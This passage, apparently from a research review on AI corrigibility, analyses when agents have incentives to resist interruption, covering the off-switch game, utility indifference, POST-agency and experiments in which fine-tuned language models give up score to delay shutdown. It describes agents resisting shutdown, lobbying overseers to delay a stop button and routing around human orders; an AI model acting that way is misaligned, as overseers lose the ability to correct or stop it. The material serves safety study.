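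Before the request, there was a 1.9% chance that the client wanted the manual and would ask the agent to stop, and a 4.5% chance that the client didn't want it and would ask. After the request, the agent should think it only about 30% likely that the manual is wanted. Its interruption loss drops to 24 units, which is below 40, so it stops at hour 2. Without the request, it would have resisted until hour 6. An agent on a completion-only job worth 100 units would also stop, because its loss after the same request would be about 30. If the request is informative enough, the agent stops regardless of the shape of the value profile.

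The standard model of this effect is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can let a human veto its plan. In the game, a human pressing the switch differs from lightning hitting the robot because only the human's choice depends on whether the plan is good.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she says no, Rob doesn't book the hotel, and the value is 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

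The gain of 8 is the expected harm that Alice prevents. There is a 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel, and in those cases the booking would leave her worse off by 20 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If acting seems better to the robot than switching off, its gain from waiting equals the expected harm that a human who judges correctly would prevent. This can't be negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt.

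That result holds even if partial work is worthless, so it gives the agent a reason to accept interruption even where the anytime argument gives none. But the game has only one decision, and the agent loses nothing by asking. An agent halfway through a long job may lose time whenever it waits for an answer.

### What an agent prefers once somebody has asked

Thorstad makes a related point with a story about a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Left to himself, the dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, which is an unconditional preference. He also has a conditional preference, which is to drop it if asked.

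Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody in it has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human may ask it to shut down. As in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that continuing could turn out badly, which lowers L in the rule. The request also gives an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes a new reason not to tamper, since tampering would mean defying somebody, and this raises k.

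How much the evidence lowers L depends on the request. Thorstad is mainly interested in requests meant to prevent a catastrophe, and such an urgent warning should change an agent's expectations a good deal. Most interruptions probably have more ordinary causes, such as somebody needing the computer for another job or the month's budget running out. These requests give almost no evidence about whether the work was going well, so an agent that believed in its work before has every reason to go on believing in it, and only its wish to comply would keep it from resisting.

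Thorstad accepts that the reply fails for agents that are badly confused about human preferences or don't care about them, but argues that those who expect shutdown to be difficult must show that agents will be like this. That seems fair as a response to Thornley's theorem, which doesn't show it. But an engineer deciding whether to rely on a particular agent probably needs evidence that the agent isn't like this.

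An agent may also obey requests to stop without being willing to receive them. A dog that always drops things when told to may still learn to eat them behind a bush, and an agent with the same preferences would stop when asked but try to avoid being asked.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of this. A risky action is worth 2 to the human if conditions are good and −50 if they are bad, while a safe action is worth 1. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes that the risky action is worth 54 when conditions are bad. This agent takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it believes that the risky action is worth more than the safe one whether conditions are good or bad.

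Carey then has the programmers build in a rule that the agent always shuts down when told to. This works as long as the human gets the chance to give the order, and the human's expected value is then 0.9. But if the faulty agent has a route that denies the human that chance, it takes it. The remedy that Soares and colleagues considered, making shutdown worth as much to the agent as continuing, is fragile here, because a small loss from the detour is enough to deter the agent and a small benefit is enough to make it take the detour.

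### Mistaken people and confident agents

Carey's agent ignores people because its objective contains an error. An agent with the right objective can also have good reason to ignore them, if people make mistakes and the agent is confident in its own judgement.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure how these two things trade off. They assume a human who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. The robot's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, the robot's gain from waiting is

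σ² × s − |μ| × r.

Here s is the average amount by which the human's chance of approving rises for each extra unit of value, and r is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ| × r is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The other term shrinks when the robot is nearly certain (a small σ) or when the human's decisions depend little on the action's value (a small s). Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would be useless.

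Neth shows how small the advantage of asking can be. Suppose Rob thinks that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so that she is 90% likely to want it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she really wants, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better to book without asking. With the earlier range of −40 to 60, that threshold is about 31%.

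Even an agent that always welcomes information may not defer. Neth explains that at an error rate of 2%, Rob has no objection to hearing Alice's answer but will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth also doubts that AI agents will always welcome information. An agent may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives special weight to the worst case or isn't sure it will draw the right conclusions from what it hears.

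The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to write down exactly what people want, which nobody knows how to do. Neth's more basic complaint is that once people can give misleading answers, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what they want, and those are presumably just as hard to get right.

Deference can fail even when nobody is mistaken. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth 3 on that system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. Code for the new system is worth 5 on that system and −5 on the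 old one, which it crashes.

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes bypassing the person, even though both want the same thing and reason perfectly.

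In a long task, the agent often knows how far along it is and what state the files are in, while the person who wants to stop it may know only that the computer is running slowly. Garber and colleagues prove that the person can safely make every decision if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. They also find that a limited channel between the two can make the agent defer less than it would with no channel, so a short progress report may not help.

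In the translation example, an agent that was 99.9% sure at the start that the client wanted the manual would still be about 96% sure after the request to stop. Its interruption loss at hour 2 would be 77 units, and it would resist. The original agent would also resist if it knew that the client stopped 30% of wanted jobs by mistake, since its loss would then be 69 units. On a job with diminishing returns, neither agent would resist at hour 2, because only 25 units of improvement remain, which is too little to make resisting worthwhile even for an agent that completely disregards the client's judgement.

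## When there is always more to gain

The argument depends on there being little left to improve when somebody interrupts the agent. An agent that cares only about making paperclips doesn't meet this condition. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls it the canonical example of a misaligned agent, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want. Nick Bostrom wrote about such an agent in 2003.

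Making paperclips is an anytime task because every finished clip stays usable after the factory closes. If the agent's objective is the number of clips that exist, every finished clip counts. An interrupted agent loses only the clips it hasn't made yet, but there are always more to make.

### A factory that never finishes

Suppose the factory makes clips worth 10 units every hour, with a 1% chance each hour that something the agent can't influence, such as an earthquake, ends production for good. The agent can then expect about 100 more hours of work and 1,000 more units. If the factory is still running 500 hours later, the agent has made 5,000 units and can still expect about 1,000 more, so its interruption loss never falls.

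Suppose that resisting loses the agent 20 units and raises its chance of continuing by 50 percentage points, as in the ten-hour job. Resisting then brings an expected 500 units for a loss of 20, at hour 500 as at hour 0. The 5,000 units the agent has made by hour 500 don't affect the decision, because it keeps them whether or not it resists.

An agent can keep everything it has made and still have a lot to lose from being interrupted. People who lose their jobs keep the wages they have already earned, but they may still fight the dismissal because of next year's wages. The route planner has little to lose because its route is already nearly as short as it can be. If the route were still poor, the planner would have a lot to lose, even though the drivers could keep that route.

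With an endless task, whether partial work counts hardly affects whether the agent resists interruption. Suppose the agent gets credit only when it ships a full container of 500 units, which takes 50 hours to fill. Its interruption loss is about 770 units when the container is empty and about 1,250 when it is an hour from full. When every unit counted as soon as it was made, the loss was about 1,000 throughout. The agent resists in all these cases.

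### Patience

So far, the agent values next month's clips as much as today's. Designers can make it less patient by lowering γ, the *discount factor* on delayed rewards in Saklakov's model. If a step is an hour and p is the hourly chance that production ends, the remaining work is worth

10/(1 − γ(1 − p))

to the agent in that model. The table applies this formula to the factory.

| Discount factor per hour | Value of a unit that arrives a day later | Value of the remaining work |
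|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 503 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 92 |
| 0.75 | 0.001 | 39 |

An agent gains by resisting when its loss from interruption would be above 40 units, so only the agent in the last row leaves the switch alone. That agent gives very little weight to future output, which makes it a poor factory manager. Suppose an eight-hour repair would permanently double the factory's output. The perfectly patient agent does the repair because it raises the value of its remaining work from 1,000 units to about 1,850. The impatient agent refuses because it values its remaining work at about 7 units with the repair and 39 without it.

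Thornley proved in 2024 that some trade-off of this kind is hard to avoid. The fact-finding agent that gave up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown is one example.

An agent that would rather shut down has the opposite problem. Suppose it prefers 6 facts today and a shutdown to 6 today and 4 tomorrow, and is patient enough to prefer 6 today and 4 tomorrow to 7 today and 2 tomorrow. It will then give up a fact today to get someone to press the button, and a more patient agent will give up more. The theorem covers any agent that can compare every pair of outcomes and whose preferences form a consistent ranking that doesn't depend on which other options are available.

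Thornley still considers impatience a promising approach. People would have to ensure that tampering with the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is patient enough to make. That seems difficult with a capable agent, which may find ways to tamper that require less sacrifice than its designers expected.

It is harder to say how many goals resemble the paperclip factory's. Thorstad discusses a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that don't discount the future. Models usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that enters it has just one future left. Few reward functions rank that future above everything the agent could reach by staying on, so under most reward functions the agent avoids shutdown if it can.

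Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later applied similar reasoning to trained agents in unfamiliar situations. They took a reward function that favours shutdown and swapped the values of two states. If the agent is patient enough, the resulting reward function doesn't favour shutdown. Thorstad objects that they assume training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. People who have learned not to steal goats or garden snakes are unlikely to steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. I think this objection is right, and that we can't learn much about what a particular trained agent values by counting possible reward functions. The objection doesn't apply to the paperclip agent, though, because we already know what that agent values.

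### Small gains

Giving a strict maximizer a limited goal, such as filling an order for 1,000 clips, may not remove its incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose filling the order is worth 100 units, and the agent has made the clips and is 99% sure that it counted them correctly. A recount would make it 99.9% sure, which adds 0.9 units of expected value. A second recount might add 0.09 units. The agent can never be completely certain, so if resisting has no downside, it resists a shutdown even during its tenth recount.

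The same goes for an agent that could make its answer slightly better. Another of Thornley's theorems limits how often the agent can treat such a small difference as a tie. Suppose the fact-finding agent can have a short run or a long one and can find between 0 and 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one, because it prefers more facts to fewer. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

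Anytime work probably makes ties between stopping and continuing rarer, because every bit of progress changes the value of the product. An agent that is sure it can't finish a completion-only task loses nothing by stopping, but an agent on an anytime task can nearly always add something. The loss from stopping may be small for most of the job without ever reaching zero.

Designers can make the gain from continuing exactly zero by having the objective treat a good enough result as perfect. If the agent gets full credit once it is 99% sure of its count, it has no reason to recount. Otherwise, the agent must lose something by resisting. A loss of 1 unit is enough to deter the agent from resisting in order to recount, but makes almost no difference in the case of the paperclip factory.

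### Goals that level off

The interruption loss can fall even if the goal has no upper limit. Suppose the clips become less valuable as the world fills up with them, so that hour t of production is worth 100/t units. The hundredth hour is then worth 1 unit and the thousandth is worth 0.1. The total value still has no upper limit, but with the same 1% risk, the loss is about 60 units at hour 100, drops below 40 after about a week, and is about 9 at hour 1,000.

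The agent's objective itself has to have this shape. If customers want fewer clips but the objective still counts every clip equally, the loss stays at 1,000.

It also matters whether the objective covers one job or a series of jobs. Suppose the agent fills one order after another, each taking ten hours and worth 100 units. The value of any single order may level off, but if the objective covers all future orders, the agent earns 10 units an hour on average, and its expected loss is about what it was in the paperclip factory. Many software agents work through queues of tasks, so a designer who wants the benefit of a levelling value profile has to make sure the objective covers only the current task.

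A limit on running time or computing power can also cap how much an agent can still gain. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, doubt that such a limit can always be high enough for the agent to do its job and low enough to be safe.

### Compensation for stopping

Designers could offset the loss instead of shrinking it, by adding L(t) to the agent's utility when somebody interrupts it. This leaves the agent indifferent to interruption, as in the model of Soares and colleagues. Stuart Armstrong described this approach in 2010 and called it *utility indifference*.

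In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press a button after six steps to stop petrol production, and each petrol car built after that counts as −2. The agent can also build only nine petrol cars in a step and use the remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

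This agent always obeys the button, switching to electric cars as soon as people press it. Until then, it lobbies for a delay, and when Holtman gave it enough influence, it delayed the press for the factory's entire life. It keeps full credit for every car it has built, but a petrol car is worth twice as much as an electric one, so each step of delay gains it another 10 units.

Holtman then compensated the agent by raising the value of electric cars built after the press. At 1.5 per car, the agent still lobbied for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Of the values Holtman tried, only 2 stopped the lobbying. Designers would have to know this number before switching the agent on, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the number too. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the compensation itself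 when the button is pressed.

Anytime work reduces the compensation whenever it reduces the loss. The paperclip agent would still need about 1,000 units whenever somebody stopped it.

A smaller payment also makes mistakes in setting it less dangerous. If the payment at hour 5 of the ten-hour job is 10% too low, the agent still loses 0.3 units by stopping when the job has diminishing returns, 5 when progress is steady and 10 when only completion counts. If resisting raises the chance of continuing by 50 percentage points, a cost of 1 unit for resisting deters the agent in the first case but not in the other two.

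Even correct compensation leaves some problems unsolved. Thornley and colleagues point out that a fully compensated agent acts as if shutdown were impossible. It gains nothing by keeping its off switch working, so it might let the switch rust or take it apart for wire. Holtman notes that Soares and colleagues also proved that the designs they considered don't ensure that any new agents the original agent builds will obey shutdown commands.

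Holtman's design meets all five of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set, provided nothing in the agent's environment is powerful enough to break its safety features. Holtman later found a case in which an agent met all five but was still less willing to accept correction than people would want. The task's value profile has little bearing on these failures, since an agent can neglect its off switch as easily during anytime work as during any other kind.

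### Agents with no preference about length

Compensation works only at an exact balance, because any small bonus breaks a tie. Thornley proposes agents that don't favour a later shutdown over an earlier one. They avoid this problem by having *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to its shutdown. The paperclip agent would prefer the life with more clips if two lives are equally long, but have no preference if they differ in length, even if one contains a hundred clips and the other a million.

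Thornley uses an example to show how this can be coherent. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. This would be impossible if each flavour had a single score, because pistachio would have to tie with two different scores. In Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

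Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that picks at random between a short life and a long one need not resist half of all shutdowns, because real agents rarely choose the length of their lives outright. They choose between actions that make a shutdown more or less likely, and resisting nearly always uses some resource. An agent that has no preference about length but uses resources to change the odds is like a person who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin, then pays to have the coin biased. The researchers expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour but call their argument "somewhat speculative".

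To test whether such agents can be trained, they used a small grid with walls and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent moves one cell at a time, and the run ends after 4 moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agent keeps credit for any coin it has collected when the run ends, so this is a small anytime task.

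The researchers trained some agents in the ordinary way, with a reward equal to the value of each coin. After 131,072 practice runs, these agents pressed the button almost every time and went on to collect the coin worth 3. This was not defiance, since nobody had asked them to stop and the button was just part of the grid. Still, partial credit did not lead them to settle for the shorter run.

The other agents trained on a reward that shrinks when they repeat themselves. The researchers grouped the runs into series of 64 and multiplied the reward in each run by

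0.9^(N − (i − 1)/2).

Here i is the number of the current run in the series, and N is how many times the agent has already chosen the length it is choosing now. Suppose an agent on its fifth run has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. The multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember earlier runs or tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time. The researchers also divided each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so that long runs wouldn't earn more reward.

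These agents pressed the button about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. The researchers scored *neutrality* with a measure of randomness, which is 1 for an even split between lengths and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. Ordinary agents averaged 0.199 and neutral ones averaged 0.995. The researchers scored *usefulness* as the share of the available coin value an agent collects given the length it has chosen. Ordinary agents scored 0.936 and neutral ones scored 0.900.

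The designers needn't know exactly how much each length is worth. In a separate grid, the researchers left out the division and varied the value of one coin. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. But a score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89% of the time, so a large difference in value does make the agent choose the length with the more valuable coin more often.

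*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. The ordinary agents scored 0 for neutrality, and the neutral ones scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. The neutral agents were also 11% or 17% more useful on the new grids, although the ordinary ones did better on the grids they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from memorizing their training grids.

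### Language models that pay for more time

*Towards shutdownable agents* also reports tests of four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The order of the answer options had partly driven the paper's earlier results, so the figures here come from the new experiments in its October 2026 revision.

One test question describes a scenario in which the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. An early shutdown leaves a usable draft that scores 3 out of 10, and a late one leaves a draft that scores 10. The chance of an early shutdown is 65%. The model can cut this to 30% by requesting extra computing priority, but the time this takes lowers the score by 2 points whether shutdown comes early or late.

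The rule for resisting applies directly. The model can give up 2 points to raise its chance of the longer run by 0.35, and the longer run is worth 7 more points. Doing so raises its expected score by 0.35 × 7 − 2 = 0.45 points. The test has 300 questions like this one, with a median gain of 0.4 points. The table shows how often each model chose to give up the points.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Neutral fine-tuning |
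|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 90% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 70% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 93% | 71% |

So these models usually gave something up for a later shutdown, even though the early draft was usable and they gained less than half a point. However, they were answering multiple-choice questions, and requesting computing priority is hardly defiance. The results are evidence that language models will take a small gain when it seems legitimate, but we can't tell from them whether the models would defy an operator for the same gain.

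Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, neutral fine-tuning reduced how often the models made the sacrifice by 17 to 27 percentage points. This wasn't just because the models had become more random. They made the sacrifice only 3 to 8% of the time when it also lowered their expected score, and they took the action at least 95% of the time when it improved their work without any sacrifice. But in the main test, which included larger gains, neutral fine-tuning reduced the rate by only 5 to 20 points, and the models still made the sacrifice 66 to 93% of the time. The training had less effect where the models had more to gain, which is a discouraging sign for anything like the paperclip factory.

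### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutral agents forgo useful work, but the usefulness score does not measure this loss. It compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length, so an agent that collects 2 coins, the most possible in a short run, gets the maximum score even if it could have collected 100 in a long one.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who treats the chance of jail as fixed, when it depends on whether he pays. The dodger reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases he would be better off having kept the money, so he doesn't pay. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each possible length of life and ignores its ability to make a longer one more likely. Thornley accepts this description. He says in his 2025 paper that such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't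 affect its chance of shutdown at any moment, but he argues that the agent can still be useful.

The mayor's speech suggests that Thorstad has a point. An assistant that could improve a draft by asking for more computing time probably should ask, but the neutral answer is not to ask. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to measure in future work. Until they do, nobody knows how much neutrality would reduce an assistant's usefulness in realistic jobs.

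How much value a neutral agent loses should depend heavily on the value profile. Suppose it chooses at random between stopping at hour 5 and hour 10 of the ten-hour job. Compared with always working the full ten hours, it loses on average about 1.5 units with diminishing returns, 25 with steady progress and 50 on the completion-only job. If the paperclip agent chose at random between 100 hours and 1,000, it would lose an average of 4,500 units compared with always working the full 1,000. That loss would hardly matter to anyone who didn't want the paperclips, but the owner of a factory that made something more useful would probably be tempted to go back to ordinary training.

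## Whether the agent is credited for partial work

Ordinary training often rewards an agent only for finished work, which can undo the benefit of an anytime task. Suppose somebody stops an agent after it has written two of the four sections of a market report. The reader can still use those two sections, but the agent may have learned to care only about finished reports.

### Usefulness, reward and goals

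It helps to keep three things apart:

- *Usefulness* is what the unfinished report is worth to its reader.
- *Reward* is a number that a training program calculates for the agent's behaviour. Training makes behaviour with a high reward more likely.
- The *learned goal* is what the trained agent tries to bring about, if it tries to bring about anything so definite.

The rule for resisting depends only on the goal the agent learned. Suppose the finished report is worth 100 units to the reader and the first two sections are worth 70. If somebody stops the agent after those two sections, an agent that wants the reader to be well informed loses 30 units, while an agent that wants to finish reports loses 100. With the figures from the ten-hour job, resisting is worthwhile if the loss is above 40, so only the agent that wants to finish reports resists.

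The same training could produce either agent. If the developers always let the agent finish, and finished reports always inform their readers, pursuing either goal earns the same reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) warns that an AI may generalize wrongly from its training examples in unfamiliar situations, even if its developers specified the goal correctly. An interruption is an unfamiliar situation for an agent that has always been able to finish.

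Examples in the shutdown literature often assume that a stopped agent gets no credit. In Hudson's version of the off-switch game, the AI gets 0 when it stops, because it has not accomplished its goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, likewise considers an agent for which shutdown means a return of 0. That is reasonable when the task is fetching coffee, but if the agent is stopped halfway through a report, 0 is right only if it places no value on the half it has written.

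### Rewards for the final answer only

In *outcome-only reinforcement learning*, a program checks a model's final answer and ignores how the model got there. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, used a standard method of this kind, called GRPO, on mathematics problems:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, each with a limit on its length.
2. A checker gives a response 1 if it ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A response that reaches the limit without an answer also gets 0.
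3. Training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

If two of the eight responses are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above the average and each of the others is 0.25 below it. (The method also rescales these numbers.) All parts of a response share its score, so a response cut off by the limit one line before the answer gets the same score as nonsense. The problem is therefore a completion-only task under this reward.

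Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), then tested it on competition problems with several limits. They also tried three other ways of treating responses that reached the limit in training. One was to leave them out. Another was to subtract a penalty that grew over the last 512 tokens before the limit, up to a full point at the limit. The third was to close the reasoning, give the model up to 120 more tokens to state an answer, and score that answer. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved. A response that ran out of tokens before giving an answer counted as wrong.

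| Treatment of cut-off responses in training | Solved within 8,000 tokens | Solved within 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Score of 0 | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Left out | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Growing penalty near the limit | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Forced answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |

The model that got 0 for cut-off responses learned to finish in time, but it also largely stopped using extra time when it had some. Across three training runs with this scoring, it wrote about 6,200 tokens on average when allowed 64,000, compared with 27,300 before training. The model that got credit for its unfinished reasoning hardly changed. It still ran past 8,000 tokens on most problems and did much better when allowed 64,000.

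So credit for partial work can greatly change how a model treats a cut-off. But these models could only respond to the limit by hurrying, and the experiment provides no evidence that a model with the same training would try to postpone a shutdown.

We can't infer a goal from the behaviour either. Zavidnyi and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't show whether the model represents the limit or has merely shifted towards shorter responses. They also produced the effect without reinforcement learning, by having the model imitate reasoning that they had cut off at 4,096 tokens and followed with a correct answer. The effect didn't appear when the model imitated reasoning that had ended naturally within that length. A habit of stopping early would explain these results just as well as a desire to finish before the limit.

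### Rewards at several cut-offs

Developers can also build credit for partial work into the whole training method. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, describe their method as training with a randomly chosen limit on the model's reasoning. In practice, they score each response at a few fixed cut-offs and weight each score by the probability of that limit, which comes to the same thing on average. It works as follows:

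1. The model reasons about a problem for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The program copies the reasoning as it stood at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.
3. It adds a prompt for the final answer to each copy, and the model writes four short answers from each.
4. A checker marks the answers. The score at each cut-off is the share of correct answers.
5. Each stretch of reasoning gets credit for the scores from the next cut-off onward, minus a baseline. The baseline depends on the scores at earlier cut-offs and on the model's other responses to the same problem.

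Suppose the scores are 0, 0.25, 1 and 1, and all four cut-offs have the same weight. The reward for the whole response is their average, 0.5625. The stretch between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, where the answer became reliable, gets credit for the last two scores. The stretch after 6,000 tokens gets credit only for the final score, and the baseline subtracts much of that credit because the score had already reached 1.

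If the reasoning ends early, its last answer also counts at the remaining cut-offs. A response that ended at 4,000 tokens would therefore score 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, for a reward of 0.1875. It would lose two-thirds of the reward it could have earned, whereas under outcome-only training it would lose all of it. This reward has the property that the second premise requires of the agent's objective, because it credits partial work and keeps crediting it after the work has stopped.

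Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They then tested it on five sets of problems, with the full 8,000 tokens and at 32 cut-offs.

| Training | Average accuracy over 32 cut-offs | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, reasoning credited only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
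| New method, reasoning credited equally at four cut-offs | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The full method beat GRPO by 3 points on average over the cut-offs. Partial credit for the reasoning added 1.1 of those points, and the other 1.9 came from other parts of the method, such as separate practice in summarizing unfinished reasoning. Accuracy at full length was 0.2 points lower with partial credit. In another comparison, partial credit also made the reasoning shorter, since it favours reaching the correct answer early.

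*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (January 2026) extends the use of cut-offs to work that can be partly right, such as trip planning. A program cuts the reasoning every 100 tokens, asks for an itinerary and scores its quality.

Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, tell the model how many tokens it has and add a progress reward at each cut-off, equal to the change in score since the last one. Their method was up to 8.3% more accurate than Qi and colleagues' when the token limit was tight. Over a full response, though, the progress rewards add up to the final score. For example, if the answer is wrong at the first two cut-offs and right at the next two, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, which sum to 1. Adding them therefore increases the reward for the final answer and makes partial answers a smaller share of the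 total.

All these methods reward models for having a good answer ready, though Wu and colleagues found that models have some of this ability without such training. But the training program always sets the cut-off and the model has no chance to delay it, so the reward can't distinguish a model that would accept stopping with a partial answer from one that would try to delay the cut-off.

### Progress payments and shutdown

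When an agent earns rewards step by step, whether it gets credit for partial work depends on what happens to those rewards when it stops.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra payments that help an agent learn faster without changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns every state a *potential*, a number that says how promising the state is. At each step, the agent receives

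γ × (new potential) − (old potential),

where γ is the discount factor. This technique is called *potential-based reward shaping*.

Take the four-section report again, with a reward of 100 for finishing it. Let the potential be 25 for each section written so far, and 0 once the work has ended for whatever reason. If γ is 1, the agent's rewards are as follows:

- It earns 25 for each of the first three sections.
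- For the fourth section, it earns 100 for the finished report and loses 75 because the potential drops to 0. That leaves 25.
- If somebody shuts it down after two sections, the potential drops from 50 to 0, and the agent loses the 50 it has earned.

If the agent is shut down before it finishes the report, it loses the payments it has already received for partial work. It therefore ends up with 100 for a finished report and nothing for an unfinished one, exactly as it would without those payments.

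This happens with any potential, because each intermediate value enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for a run of N steps,

total with payments = total without them + γ^N × (potential at the end) − (potential at the start).

If the potential is 0 at every possible end, the added rewards change the agent's total reward by the same amount whatever it does, so they don't affect its choices. This also holds with discounting. With γ at 0.9, the added rewards for the four sections are 22.5, 20, 17.5 and −75. Discounted back to the start, they are 22.5, 18, 14.2 and −54.7, which add up to zero.

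Ng and colleagues did not consider what the potential should be at a goal. Grześ argues that it has to be 0 wherever a run ends, including when a program stops the run after a fixed number of steps. A shutdown also ends a run, so by this argument the potential has to be 0 there too.

Now suppose the designer lets the agent keep its credit if somebody shuts it down, but a finished report still earns 100 in total. The table shows the interruption loss at each stage.

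| Sections written | No progress payments | Credit withdrawn at shutdown | Credit kept at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

If an agent benefits from resisting interruption whenever its loss would be above 40, it resists throughout when it has to give back its credit for partial work, but stops resisting after the third section when it keeps that credit.

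Without the condition about the finished report, progress rewards could increase the agent's loss from a shutdown. If the potential were 100 for a finished report and the agent kept that too, it would earn 200 for finishing. It would then lose 150 if it were shut down after two sections, compared with 100 if there were no progress rewards.

Grześ warned designers that kept credit can make an agent choose the wrong ending. In one example, the agent can end in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Unless the agent discounts very steeply, it prefers the ending with no reward. The same could happen with shutdown. If an agent got 120 in kept credit for an unfinished report and 100 for a finished one, it would do best by getting somebody to stop it. Soares and colleagues found this problem with rewarding shutdown too much.

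A small detail of a training program can decide whether the agent keeps its credit for partial work when a run ends. The simplest option is to give no further reward, which lets the agent keep what it has earned. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last reward to 0 to keep the best behaviour unchanged, but explains in the 2017 paper that this doesn't work. To take the credit back, the program has to give a final negative reward. So two agents could earn identical rewards for every section they write but lose different amounts when somebody shuts them down.

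### What interruptions teach during training

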